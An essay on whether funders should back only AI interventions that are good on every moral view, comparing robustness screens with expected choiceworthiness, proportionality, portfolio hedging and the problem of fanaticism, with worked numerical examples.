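# Costs and blind spots of seeking morally robust AI interventions

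## Testing an AI intervention against many moral views

In discussions of AI risk, a project is morally robust if it is good on every moral view that a reasonable person might hold. A moral view is a set of beliefs about what makes outcomes or actions good or bad. Some funders, researchers and campaigners working on AI want to back only morally robust projects. They expect that people will have to make major decisions about AI long before anyone settles questions such as whether it matters that future generations exist, and they would rather not base those decisions on one contested answer.

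An AI intervention is any deliberate action meant to change how AI development turns out. Alignment research aims to produce AI systems that reliably do what their developers or users intend. Proposals for delay would have companies or governments postpone the most powerful systems for months or decades. Rules for developers might require companies to test a model before release or report accidents. Protections for AI systems would restrict what people may do to them, in case some can suffer or flourish.

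### What extinction costs on different moral views

Much of this work is urgent because advanced AI might kill everyone. Most people think that would be very bad, but they disagree about why, and the reason affects how much anyone should give up to prevent it. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) sorts the positions by whether a catastrophe that ends humanity differs ethically from one that does not. On equivalence views, humanity's ending makes no difference in itself, and extinction is bad only because of the harm to those who die. On further-loss views, the end of humanity is a loss on top of the deaths. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without humans would be better.

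Behind these positions stand broader moral views, and four families of them come up constantly in arguments about AI.

Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. The future could hold far more people than the present, so on this view extinction would forfeit nearly all possible value, and even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. The philosopher Owen Clifton points out, in an abstract published by Queen's University, that a dystopia can contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia, which makes the sum a poor explanation of why losing a utopia would be so terrible.

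On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then bad because it kills billions of people, but the absence of later generations harms nobody. The independent researcher Michael St Jules summed up the view as "Make people happy, not make happy people" in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on an online forum. St Jules concluded that if humanity survives, its descendants will vastly outnumber the people now alive, so the priority should be how well those descendants fare.

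In practice, downside-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating good futures. If humanity survives and spreads, it might create suffering on an enormous scale, so on these views it is unclear whether preventing extinction does any good.

Duty-based views judge actions by obligations and rights, and give total wellbeing a smaller role or none. Killing everyone would violate everyone's rights, so these views condemn most ways of causing human extinction. That objection doesn't apply if humanity unanimously chooses to end itself, since nobody alive would have a complaint. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even this would wrong the people in the past who sacrificed their lives, health and livelihoods for future generations.

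One policy can therefore have several independent justifications. The reference article *Ethics of existential risk* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's five foundations for reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a collapse that permanently ruins humanity's prospects). They appeal to the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's cosmic significance. A planner who finds the argument from the future unconvincing may still accept the one from the present.

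### The robustness screen

The wish for robustness becomes a rule once someone writes down which views count. Call that list the menu of views and number its members 1 to n. For an intervention a, let Vᵢ(a) be the value of carrying out a if view i is correct, measured against a baseline, which is the course of events without a. The sign of a on view i is positive if a makes things better than the baseline and negative if it makes them worse. A robustness screen passes a only if

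Vᵢ(a) > 0 for every view i on the menu.

The screen uses signs and ignores sizes, so a trivial loss on one view blocks an intervention just as a catastrophic loss would. It also doesn't rank the interventions that pass. Because the inequality is strict, an intervention fails if its value is zero on any view. One forum user who holds a person-affecting view wrote during the same week of debate, in *Discussion Thread*, that human extinction through falling fertility would be no great moral catastrophe. If work to prevent that kind of extinction is worth exactly zero on such a view, it fails, even though its value isn't negative on any of the views tested. A planner could soften the rule by requiring only that the value be negative on no view and positive on at least one.

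Vᵢ(a) also depends on facts. Two people with identical morals can disagree about whether an AI pause would be good or bad because one expects rapid progress on safety and the other expects none. The word "worldview" refers to a moral view together with beliefs about evidence and about how change happens.

The table applies the screen to four interventions. The signs are illustrative, and a defender of any of these views could dispute some of them.

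| Intervention | Total utilitarian | Person-affecting | Downside-focused | Duty-based | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | + | + | + | + | Yes |
| Safety tests before release | + | + | + | + | Yes |
| Delaying advanced AI by 50 years | + | − | + | + | No |
| Legal protections for AI systems | + | − | + | + | No |

Alignment research gets a plus on downside-focused views, even though these views give little support to preventing extinction, because alignment also affects what kind of future follows. The essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* rates extinction-risk reduction as unlikely to be promising on these views and AI alignment as probably positive, especially with certain precautions. The row of pluses for safety tests depends on the assumption that they catch some dangerous models and take little time, since slow enough tests would amount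 to a delay.

A 50-year delay gets a minus because people would die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates the tradeoff from a person-affecting standpoint. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose also that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching now rather than never lengthens the average remaining life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the cut-off would fall to one third.

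A 50-year delay is bad for most people now alive because they would not live to see it end. The same delay can be good by an impersonal standard, which also counts generations that may or may not come to exist. Bostrom cites his own 2003 result that even very long delays can be best by that standard if they lower existential risk. In many of his models, a brief pause just before full deployment is good for existing people, so a short delay might be acceptable under many moral views even if a long one is not.

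Protections for AI systems get pluses because such systems might have wellbeing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) imagines that you are offered ten dollars to press a button that would supposedly torture the person in a video, but you are unsure whether pressing it really harms anyone. The paper argues that pressing is plainly wrong, and that it would be reasonable to be at least as confident that some AI systems today have wellbeing as that the button harms someone. The person-affecting minus assumes a narrower reading, in which the protections burden living humans and benefit systems that may never exist. A planner who counts AI systems that will exist anyway could enter a plus instead.

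### Other rules for acting under moral uncertainty

Philosophers have proposed several rules for people who are unsure which moral view is right, and most of them require a credence in each view: a degree of belief from 0 to 1, written cᵢ. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option on a given view, and the expectation weights each view by its credence:

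EC(a) = c₁V₁(a) + c₂V₂(a) + … + cₙVₙ(a).

MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Someone who has not worked out whether the 1000th digit of π is a 7 should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, even though the answer is a necessary truth. In another example, Sophie will not eat persons but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. MacAskill and colleagues find it bizarre to suppose that her choice of dinner should depend on which it is.

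But the sum needs a common scale for all the views, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give the example of comparing an absolutist ethics, which sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, with a form of utilitarianism that only ranks them as better or worse.

My Favourite Theory needs no common scale for comparing moral theories. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* defines an act as appropriate under this rule if it is maximally choiceworthy on the theory in which the decision-maker has most credence. But the rule ignores how much is at stake. Someone 51% sure of a view on which an act is fine, and 49% sure of one on which it is gravely wrong, would go ahead even if the alternative were at worst slightly wrong. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson adds that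 over a sequence of choices the rule can lead someone to do worse, in expected moral value, on every theory they have any credence in.

A planner can also divide resources by credence, spending 60% of the budget according to a view that has 60% of the credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this Proportionality, and they give a case in which the rules recommend different choices. Jane wants to give away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. With illustrative numbers, spending everything on fertility is worth +10 to the utilitarian and −10 to the anti-natalist, spending it all on contraception is worth −10 and +10, and spending it all on nets is worth +3 to both.

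If Jane divides the money between the programmes the two theories favour, their effects cancel out and she might as well have kept it. If she follows her favourite theory, even a slight preference for one over the other sends all the money to fertility or all of it to contraception. Only the nets pass the screen, and without them no option would. Buying the nets is a mistake under both theories, since each recommends a better use for the money, but the screen tests only whether an option beats the baseline.

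Expected choiceworthiness also favours the nets when Jane is evenly torn, provided the two scales are comparable. But if her credence in utilitarianism is p, the fertility programme scores 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which exceeds the nets' 3 once p passes 0.65. At 70% credence, maximising expected choiceworthiness would lead her to fund the fertility programme, whereas under the screen she would still buy nets, even at 99%.

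In another of their cases, the moral views conflict less sharply. Jane chooses between deworming pills for children abroad and soup kitchens at home. She has 60% credence in a view on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a view with the opposite ratio. Both charities do some good on both views, so both pass the screen, and a planner who relies on it still needs another rule for dividing the money. If Jane spends d% on deworming, expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This rises with d, so maximizing it gives everything to deworming. Proportionality gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

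Other proposals treat the moral views as parties to a negotiation. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and recommends doing whatever that parliament would decide. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a share of the budget and let the theories' imaginary representatives make deals. In the first of Jane's cases, the representatives agree on bed nets because each prefers them to no agreement.

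### The case for seeking robustness

The screen requires less information than these rivals. A planner doesn't need to assign credences to moral views or put their values on a common scale. The scale doesn't matter because multiplying every value on a view by a thousand leaves the signs unchanged. This is an advantage when people cannot say whether they are 20% or 40% confident in a moral view, let alone how a violated right compares with a lost life.

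It also suits people who distrust their own moral judgment. One contributor to *Discussion Thread* felt uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure that there is one, because visions that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now. Choosing a project that is good on many views gives such people some protection if their own vision is bad. The screen guards against doing harm for the same reason. Planners who follow a favourite theory or maximise expected choiceworthiness will sometimes do what is terrible on a view they take seriously. The screen rules this out as long as that view is among those tested and the planners have correctly judged whether the intervention is good or bad on it. They may still stand by while something terrible happens, since leaving the baseline alone is always allowed.

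A more practical argument is that people with different morals can form a coalition to work on a project that all of them count as good. When Toby Tremlett, who organised the March 2025 symposium, invited questions for it, he gave the example of whether any work to improve the future has moral support as wide as work to prevent extinction. William MacAskill, one of the guests, agreed with a participant that preventing extinction draws the broader coalition. He tried to put a number on it using the US government's value of a statistical life, about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. Tremlett and another participant doubted the extrapolation, because officials use the figure for far smaller trade-offs. The objection seems right, but the broader coalition hardly depends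 on the figure, because people can want to stay alive without holding a moral theory.

That is also why the coalition argument is weak support for the screen. The argument depends on how many people support an intervention, whereas the screen depends on which moral views do. The contributor who worried about bad visions claimed only that most moral frameworks recommend reducing extinction risk, admitted that some do not, and had seen no other idea for shaping the future with support as wide. Elsewhere in the thread, a negative utilitarian, for whom only the reduction of suffering matters, wrote that there is nothing bad about extinction itself. If the screen includes that view, preventing extinction fails, however many people support it.

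Tremlett's question may nonetheless have an answer, depending on what "extinction" means. The debate defined it as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. MacAskill pointed out that an AI takeover could wipe out humans but leave a civilisation of AI systems behind, which would not count as extinction. By that definition, most alignment research aims to improve the future rather than prevent extinction. It may well have wider moral support than preventing extinction, since it also appeals to some people whose main concern is suffering.

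An intervention that fails the screen may still be worth pursuing. MacAskill accepted that extinction prevention has wider support, but still preferred to put the next unit of effort into the neglected work of making the future better. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other interventions rival the reduction of existential risk in expected value. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has the impression that people who give great weight to the far future have already shifted towards other AI risks. If even one of the moral views tested rates such an intervention negatively, the screen rejects it, however large the gain on the other views, and so may discard a great deal of value.

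The other doubt is that the choice of moral views may determine which interventions pass before anyone examines them. Adding a view can remove interventions from the list of those that pass but can never restore one. In the table above, both failures come from the person-affecting view. Without it, all four interventions pass, including the 50-year delay. If a pro-extinctionist view were added to the original set, alignment research would also fail, along with anything else whose main effect is to keep humanity alive.

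## The value lost by backing only widely supported work

How much value such a rule loses depends on what else a planner could have funded. In March 2025, users of the forum that hosted Tremlett's symposium spent a week debating whether the next talented person or the next grant should go towards reducing the chance of extinction or towards improving the future if we survive. The rule might lose a great deal of value in this choice. Most moral views give some support to preventing extinction, but any particular plan for a better future has less support because people disagree about what would make the future better.

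A screen that includes negative utilitarianism might reject both kinds of work, so the debate is about a milder rule of backing whatever most moral views support.

### A model of survival and flourishing

William MacAskill and Philip Trammell compare the two kinds of work with a simple model. They present it in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a companion to a series of essays from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI:

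expected value of the future ≈ S × F.

S, for surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

To reach this result, they split the expected value of the future into two cases, one where we avoid catastrophe and one where we don't. They define a catastrophe as anything that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value, so the catastrophe case adds almost nothing to the total. They also assume that nothing we do today changes the chance of surviving in later centuries. That chance therefore multiplies the value of every option equally and doesn't affect the comparison. Survival is a stricter standard here than in the forum debate. If AI systems took over and built a civilisation of almost no value,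 humanity would not have survived as the model defines it, even though intelligent life would continue.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses an example in which S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10, and so would raising F from 10% to 12.5%, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10. F also has far more room to improve. Raising it to 100% would add 0.72, which is 36 times the 0.02 gained by removing the risk.

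In general, that ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), which is very sensitive to S and F. The first four rows below use pairs of values that MacAskill and Trammell discuss, and the last is for someone pessimistic about survival.

| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from raising F to 100% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
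| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

MacAskill and Trammell settle on a ratio of about 100. But Greg Colbourn, a donor who took part in Tremlett's symposium and campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thinks AI has roughly a 90% chance of wiping out the biosphere this century unless governments enforce a moratorium. For him S is about 10%, so survival offers the larger gain as long as F is above 10%. F also depends on one's moral view, and could be well above 50% for someone who thinks value stops growing once a good society fills the solar system.

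MacAskill and Trammell add that worlds where we prevent a catastrophe are probably worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. If we learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe, the probability that we live in the badly run world rises to (0.5 × 0.38) / 0.20 = 95%. The expected value of F in the world we saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what we would estimate from the 10% average.

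They mention an argument in the other direction. If algorithms can become far more efficient than today's, an AI takeover may be more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also produce more value with its computers. The worlds that need saving would then be unusually valuable. They find this argument less convincing but accept that the matter is debatable.

A more basic assumption is that F is positive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a surviving civilisation could easily make things worse than nothing, for example by spreading suffering wild animals to other planets or by mistreating digital beings. It concludes that some ways of trying to improve the far future could do harm. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two essays in the series, replied to a similar question in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep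 the argument focused, and that they did not regard such futures as very unlikely.

If F is negative, raising S does harm, but raising F still does good. One participant in *Discussion Thread* therefore thought that improving the future was the more robust goal, provided that anyone can do it. This seems right in the abstract, but wide agreement that the future should be better does little to help a planner choose a particular improvement.

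### Does wide support make work more valuable?

Even if F offers the larger gain, a donor also needs to know how many others are already working on it and how much difference extra effort would make. A symposium participant, OscarD, pointed out that wide support affects both. More allies make it easier to prevent extinction, but they also leave less for the next person to do. Tremlett's guests had to say which effect was stronger, and MacAskill chose the second.

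His trillion-dollar estimate, based on the official value of a life, was part of that answer. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he took the figure as a sign of hidden demand that would turn into money and political attention as the dangers became more obvious. He saw almost no such demand for goals like putting the resources of other star systems to their best use.

Christopher Clay replied that the official value of a life reflects a government's wish to avoid blame. *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric* develops this objection by contrasting the US transport department's figure of $13.2 million per life with the average fine for a workplace death, about $12,000. The comparison is weak because a fine is a penalty and doesn't measure what anyone would pay to prevent the death. A commenter suggested using what Britain's health service will pay for an extra year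 of life, which implies about $3 million per life. Even at that price, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth roughly $1 trillion, because it prevents about 340,000 expected deaths in the United States. The price of a life is therefore a smaller problem for MacAskill's estimate than the extrapolation Tremlett doubted.

It is also unclear how neglected flourishing is. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, counts about ten people who work specifically on reaching a near-best future. But one contributor to *Discussion Thread* said that nearly all political movements want to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume a world that works much as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people are planning for a time when AI can do most of what humans can. The number of people who support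 the work also depends on its description. David Moss suggested at the symposium that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risk from AI, although his team's early research did not suggest this.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. Combined with a hundredfold advantage in scale, these ranges imply that a unit of effort does 10 to 1,000 times as much good when directed at flourishing rather than survival. Yet Forethought concludes only that flourishing is at least comparable in priority to survival and that a mix of both kinds of work is best. This caution makes sense because MacAskill and Trammell trust their tractability estimate least. They admit that it may be much easier to mobilise people who already want to stay alive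 than to make people care about something new.

### Can anyone steer the long-run future?

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the symposium's clearest reason for doubt, which is that extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo a change in values or institutions. He asked whether MacAskill's case therefore depends on lock-in, an event after which some value or institution persists more or less indefinitely.

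MacAskill said that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth irreversibly ends at about 1% to 5%, so lock-in could be more likely than that and still be unlikely. AI systems could enforce a set of laws forever, perhaps on behalf of rulers who no longer die of old age. Whoever settles a star system first might also be able to hold it against any attacker. He added that early decisions can matter indirectly. For example, a precedent about the rights of digital beings could shape a permanent settlement decades later. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he had not thought about it much.

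Davidmanheim (2025) argued in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that we know the main sources of extinction risk and some ways to reduce them, while nobody has much evidence about how to guide a civilisation for centuries. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, replied that we could build powerful AI agents with stable goals that we understand. John argued that such agents would last indefinitely and could overcome natural obstacles, so choosing their goals would be a predictable way to shape the future. Davidmanheim answered that giving such agents the right goals is AI alignment, which most people already see as work on survival.

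That answer weakens the contrast between the two kinds of work, which others thought was weak from the start. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva saw little point in the debate because few interventions predictably serve one goal, survival or a better future, rather than the other. OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. More caution in the transition to superintelligence would serve both goals. The rights of digital minds would matter more for a better future, and keeping control of AI systems would matter more for survival. When projects serve both goals, insisting on wide support loses little value.

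John also took a darker view, that attempts to change the long-run future are power grabs by people with a particular set of values. He called this cynical and oversimplified but said it was roughly what he believed. If so, there is a good case for insisting on wide support, because it would stop a small group from deciding the future for everyone else. John instead concluded that plans that shift power only later face less opposition and are more neglected, because powerful people compete fiercely for power today but few compete for control of the distant future. This is a reason for concern, since the lack of opposition is partly due to the fact that many of the people who would lose power do not exist yet.

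MacAskill rejects committing to one vision of an ideal society. In *Better Futures* he recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have very little existential risk and leave room for many moral views. Some of the steps he proposes, such as preventing military coups that rely on AI, would appeal to people who agree on little else, but others, such as rights for AI systems, would not. Requiring wide support loses the most value when the controversial steps are also the valuable ones.

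### Measuring the loss

The loss from a robustness screen differs from one moral view to another. On view i, it is the value of the best available intervention minus the value of the best one that passes:

Lᵢ = max Vᵢ(a) over all a − max Vᵢ(a) over those a that pass.

If nothing passes, the second term is zero, because the planner stays at the baseline.

If work on flourishing is k times as valuable per dollar as work on survival, a donor who funds only survival loses a fraction 1 − 1/k of the value their money could have produced. MacAskill and Trammell's guesses imply that k is at least 10, which would make the loss at least 90%. If nobody can steer the long-run future, k is below 1 and the donor loses nothing.

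John's choices suggest that few people act on such figures alone. At the symposium he estimated that the default future would realise 0.0001% of all possible value. On that estimate, raising the chance of realising 1% of that value by one percentage point would be worth 100 times as much as preventing extinction. He still spends more of his resources on preventing extinction, partly because he does not want to die in his thirties.

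An example with two moral views and three interventions shows where the loss comes from. Each intervention costs one unit of money.

| Intervention | Value on view 1 | Value on view 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −5 | No |
| B | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| C | −10 | 20 | No |

View 1 could be total utilitarianism and view 2 a downside-focused view. A might be a network of shelters that helps humanity survive, B a safety test for new AI models, and C a ban on building AI systems that may be able to suffer.

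Only B passes. The loss is 100 − 10 = 90 on view 1 and 20 − 2 = 18 on view 2. Without a common scale, nobody can add these losses or say that the first is five times as large as the second.

### Screening the whole portfolio

Now suppose the planner has two units of money. If the screen applies to each project separately, the planner can only buy B twice, which gives 20 on view 1 and 4 on view 2. Buying A and C instead gives 90 on view 1 (100 − 10) and 15 on view 2 (−5 + 20). This is better on both views, although neither project passes the screen on its own. Screening projects one by one can therefore be worse on every moral view than screening the portfolio as a whole.

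*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) recommends choosing a portfolio of interventions that is better than doing nothing according to every worldview one finds plausible, even if each intervention might do harm according to some of them. In the main example, a health programme in a poor country brings people between 100 and 200 units of expected benefit per unit of money. Its effect on farmed animals is between −300 and 50, partly because people who live longer may eat more meat, and its effect on wild animals is between −50 and 50. St Jules combines the programme with one project for farmed animals and one for wild animals, in the proportions one to four to five. Every group then benefits overall, even if each uncertain effect takes its worst value.

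Not every pair of opposed projects works. Suppose one project is worth a on view 1 and −b on view 2, while the other is worth −c on view 1 and d on view 2, with all four numbers positive. If the planner buys t units of the second for each unit of the first, the mixture passes when a − tc > 0 and td − b > 0. So t must lie between b/d and a/c, and there is room between them only if

a × d > b × c.

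A and C easily meet this condition, because 100 × 20 = 2,000 is greater than 5 × 10 = 50. The fertility and contraception programmes in Kaczmarek and colleagues' example do not meet it, because both products are 100. A portfolio helps when each project does much more good on one view than harm on the other. Like the original screen, the condition does not require a common scale, because rescaling one view multiplies both sides by the same factor.

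Judging a whole portfolio requires more information than the original screen. A planner who knows only whether each project is good or bad on each view can't distinguish the pair A and C from Jane's two programmes. The planner also needs to know how good or bad each project is on each view, and some moral views don't supply such numbers. St Jules points out that on some duty-based theories nothing can make up for breaking a rule. If A's −5 on view 2 represents a broken promise or a violated right under such a theory, no amount of C will compensate for it, and any portfolio that contains A fails.

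### Limits of the portfolio approach

The calculations so far assume that a planner can buy any amount of a project and that each unit does as much good as the last. A donor with one unit of money could then spend half on A and half on C and get (45, 7.5), which still beats B. Many AI interventions can't be divided or repeated like this. Half a treaty may achieve nothing, and a country can adopt a ban on some kind of AI system only once. If only one unit of C is available, it can balance three units of A but not four, since 4 × −5 + 20 = 0 and the screen requires a total above zero. A funder with a large budget would soon have to return to B.

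The approach also needs someone to decide on the whole portfolio. If one donor funds A because it is good on view 1, and the donor who was meant to fund C spends the money on something else, the result is (100, −5). St Jules asks whether the relevant portfolio is each individual's or the whole community's, and doubts that there is any fundamental reason to use the community's. The choice still matters a lot in practice. If the community's portfolio is the relevant one, and the community already spends heavily on extinction risk, people who worry that this work is harmful on some views should put their own effort into offsetting the harm. St Jules expects this to shift effort towards animals and the prevention of extreme suffering. Two donors with different moral views could also agree to fund A and C together.

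Delaying the offsetting project also creates a risk. St Jules notes that a planner can rely on someone doing it later. But if A goes ahead now and C follows with probability q, the expected value on view 2 is −5 + 20q, which is positive only if q is above 25%. Similarly, promising to look after the welfare of AI systems once humanity is safe is a hedge only if people are likely enough to keep the promise.

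The estimates may also be wrong, and their errors may be correlated. Suppose A's effect on view 2 could really be −15 instead of −5, and C's could be 10 instead of 20. The pair still passes if only one estimate is wrong, because −15 + 20 and −5 + 10 both equal 5. If both are wrong, the total is −5 and the pair fails. If each error has a 10% chance and they are independent, both occur 1% of the time. If they share a cause, such as a mistaken belief about which AI systems can suffer, both may occur up to 10% of the time.

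St Jules's method guards against this by using a range for each effect and adding up the worst values. A planner who knew that A's effect might be as low as −15 and C's as low as 10 would buy two units of C for each unit of A. That gives 80 on view 1 and at least 5 on view 2. The protection fails if the ranges are too narrow.

An attempt by a reader who posts as Pagw to hedge a real donation shows how easily that can happen. Pagw assumed that saving one life from malaria adds 60 years of human life and that each of those years keeps ten more animals on farms. Pagw then used an estimate that a charity campaigning against battery cages improves ten hen-years per dollar, and counted each improved hen-year as a tenth as good as keeping a hen off the farm for a year. The offset comes to 60 × 10 / (10 × 0.1) = $600, about a fifth of the cost of saving the life. St Jules liked the approach but worried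 that cage-free campaigns might themselves do harm, at least in the short term, because more hens die on cage-free farms. If so, the $600 would add to the harm it was meant to offset.

In 2025 another reader, Nicolas Mace, raised a more fundamental objection. If the different effects can be added on a common scale, a portfolio with a positive total must contain at least one project with a positive total, and Mace asked why a funder wouldn't put all the money into that project. With A and C, someone who gives the two views equal weight and treats their units as comparable gets 47.5 for A and only 5 for C, so would fund only A. St Jules largely accepted the point. Hedging of this kind is mainly for people who can't put their moral views on a common scale, or who especially dislike the risk of making things worse.

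St Jules adds up worst cases, so even a portfolio can pass under a given view only if at least one available project is clearly good under that view. One reader objected that unpredictable long-run effects may leave no project that meets this condition.

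## Protection against moral views with enormous stakes

A planner who backs only robust projects may give up a lot of value but may gain protection against fanaticism. Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of, or a small credence in, enormous value outweigh any moderate, certain good. Total utilitarianism is the usual example, because it sets no limit on how good a future can be.

### Common-sense Eutopia

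At Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a future he called Common-sense Eutopia. A very large population lives very well, and people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have complete scientific knowledge, war has ended, and the Earth is a natural paradise again. But this society never leaves the solar system, and it ends in about five billion years, after the Sun's red giant phase.

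A civilisation from Earth could affect about 10²² stars, so a society that settled them all could be more than 10²² times as large as Common-sense Eutopia. If value grows in proportion to resources, as total utilitarians usually assume, it would also be more than 10²² times as good. A 1-in-10²² chance of creating that society, with near-term extinction otherwise, would then be better than a guarantee of Common-sense Eutopia. MacAskill called this "wild" and said no other problem for classical utilitarianism seemed as serious to him.

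Tyler John asked whether MacAskill objected only to the tiny probability, or whether he would still deny that the larger society was so much better if it were certain. John thought that the case for giving priority to the far future relies on adding up value in this way. MacAskill replied that tiny probabilities were only part of the problem. He also thought it wrong to give up Common-sense Eutopia for a 10% chance of a version 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If the smaller society is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, so a total utilitarian should take it. An AI developer who accepted such gambles could justify launching a system that would probably kill everyone.

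MacAskill thought the future could still matter far more than the present even if value doesn't rise in proportion to the number of happy people. John asked where the growth would stop, since it would be a strange moral truth that 10¹² people are great but more add nothing. Another participant, Seth Herd, asked who is worth less than the others if the sum isn't linear. MacAskill had no answer he liked. He said views on which extra value diminishes are also very problematic, and called the subject "impossibility theorem territory".

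Lukas Gloor's reason for refusing the gamble doesn't require a limit on value. Common-sense Eutopia offers continuity to people who are already alive, and many of them have goals that need few resources. Gloor didn't want other considerations to completely outweigh this. That is a good reason for anyone who, unlike total utilitarians, gives existing people special weight.

### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

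It is hard to find a theory that refuses the gamble without having other strange results. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the payoff is a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but the chance of receiving it is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

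Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive features. It may be fanatical (they say "reckless") and imply that the final ticket is worth taking. It may be timid, so that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, chooses the first. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria with certainty or to fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible, and Wilkinson concludes that funding it is better, however small the chance. This goes against most people's intuitions, but Wilkinson doesn't trust intuitions about small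 probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has absurd consequences. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than a safe option, however large the prize. But the total value of the world also includes things nobody can change, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, which we don't know. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, including it makes the long shot better, because the long shot is then at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value. Yet a historian who discovered exactly how good those lives were would again judge the long shot no better, whatever the discovery. Someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore sometimes choose a long shot while knowing that more research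 would certainly change their mind. They can avoid this only by letting their ranking depend on the facts of ancient history, which Wilkinson also considers absurd.

This is a serious problem for anyone who is sure that value adds up without limit, as Wilkinson assumes for most of the argument. But the argument doesn't show that someone with only a little credence in total utilitarianism should act on that view.

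### When one moral view outweighs the rest

Expected choiceworthiness can lead to that conclusion anyway. Suppose a planner has 99% credence in a view on which project A is worth 1 more than project B, and 1% credence in a view on which B is worth 1,000,000 more than A. B's expected choiceworthiness is then higher by 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about 9,999. A would rank higher only if the planner's credence in the second view fell below about one in a million.

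The same thing can happen with views that don't involve large populations. Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) discusses theories that forbid acts such as murder in all circumstances. A natural way to represent such a ban is to give the act infinitely negative value, but then any credence in the theory outweighs every finite consideration. If the planner also has some credence in a view on which the act is infinitely good, the sum is undefined and the rule gives no answer.

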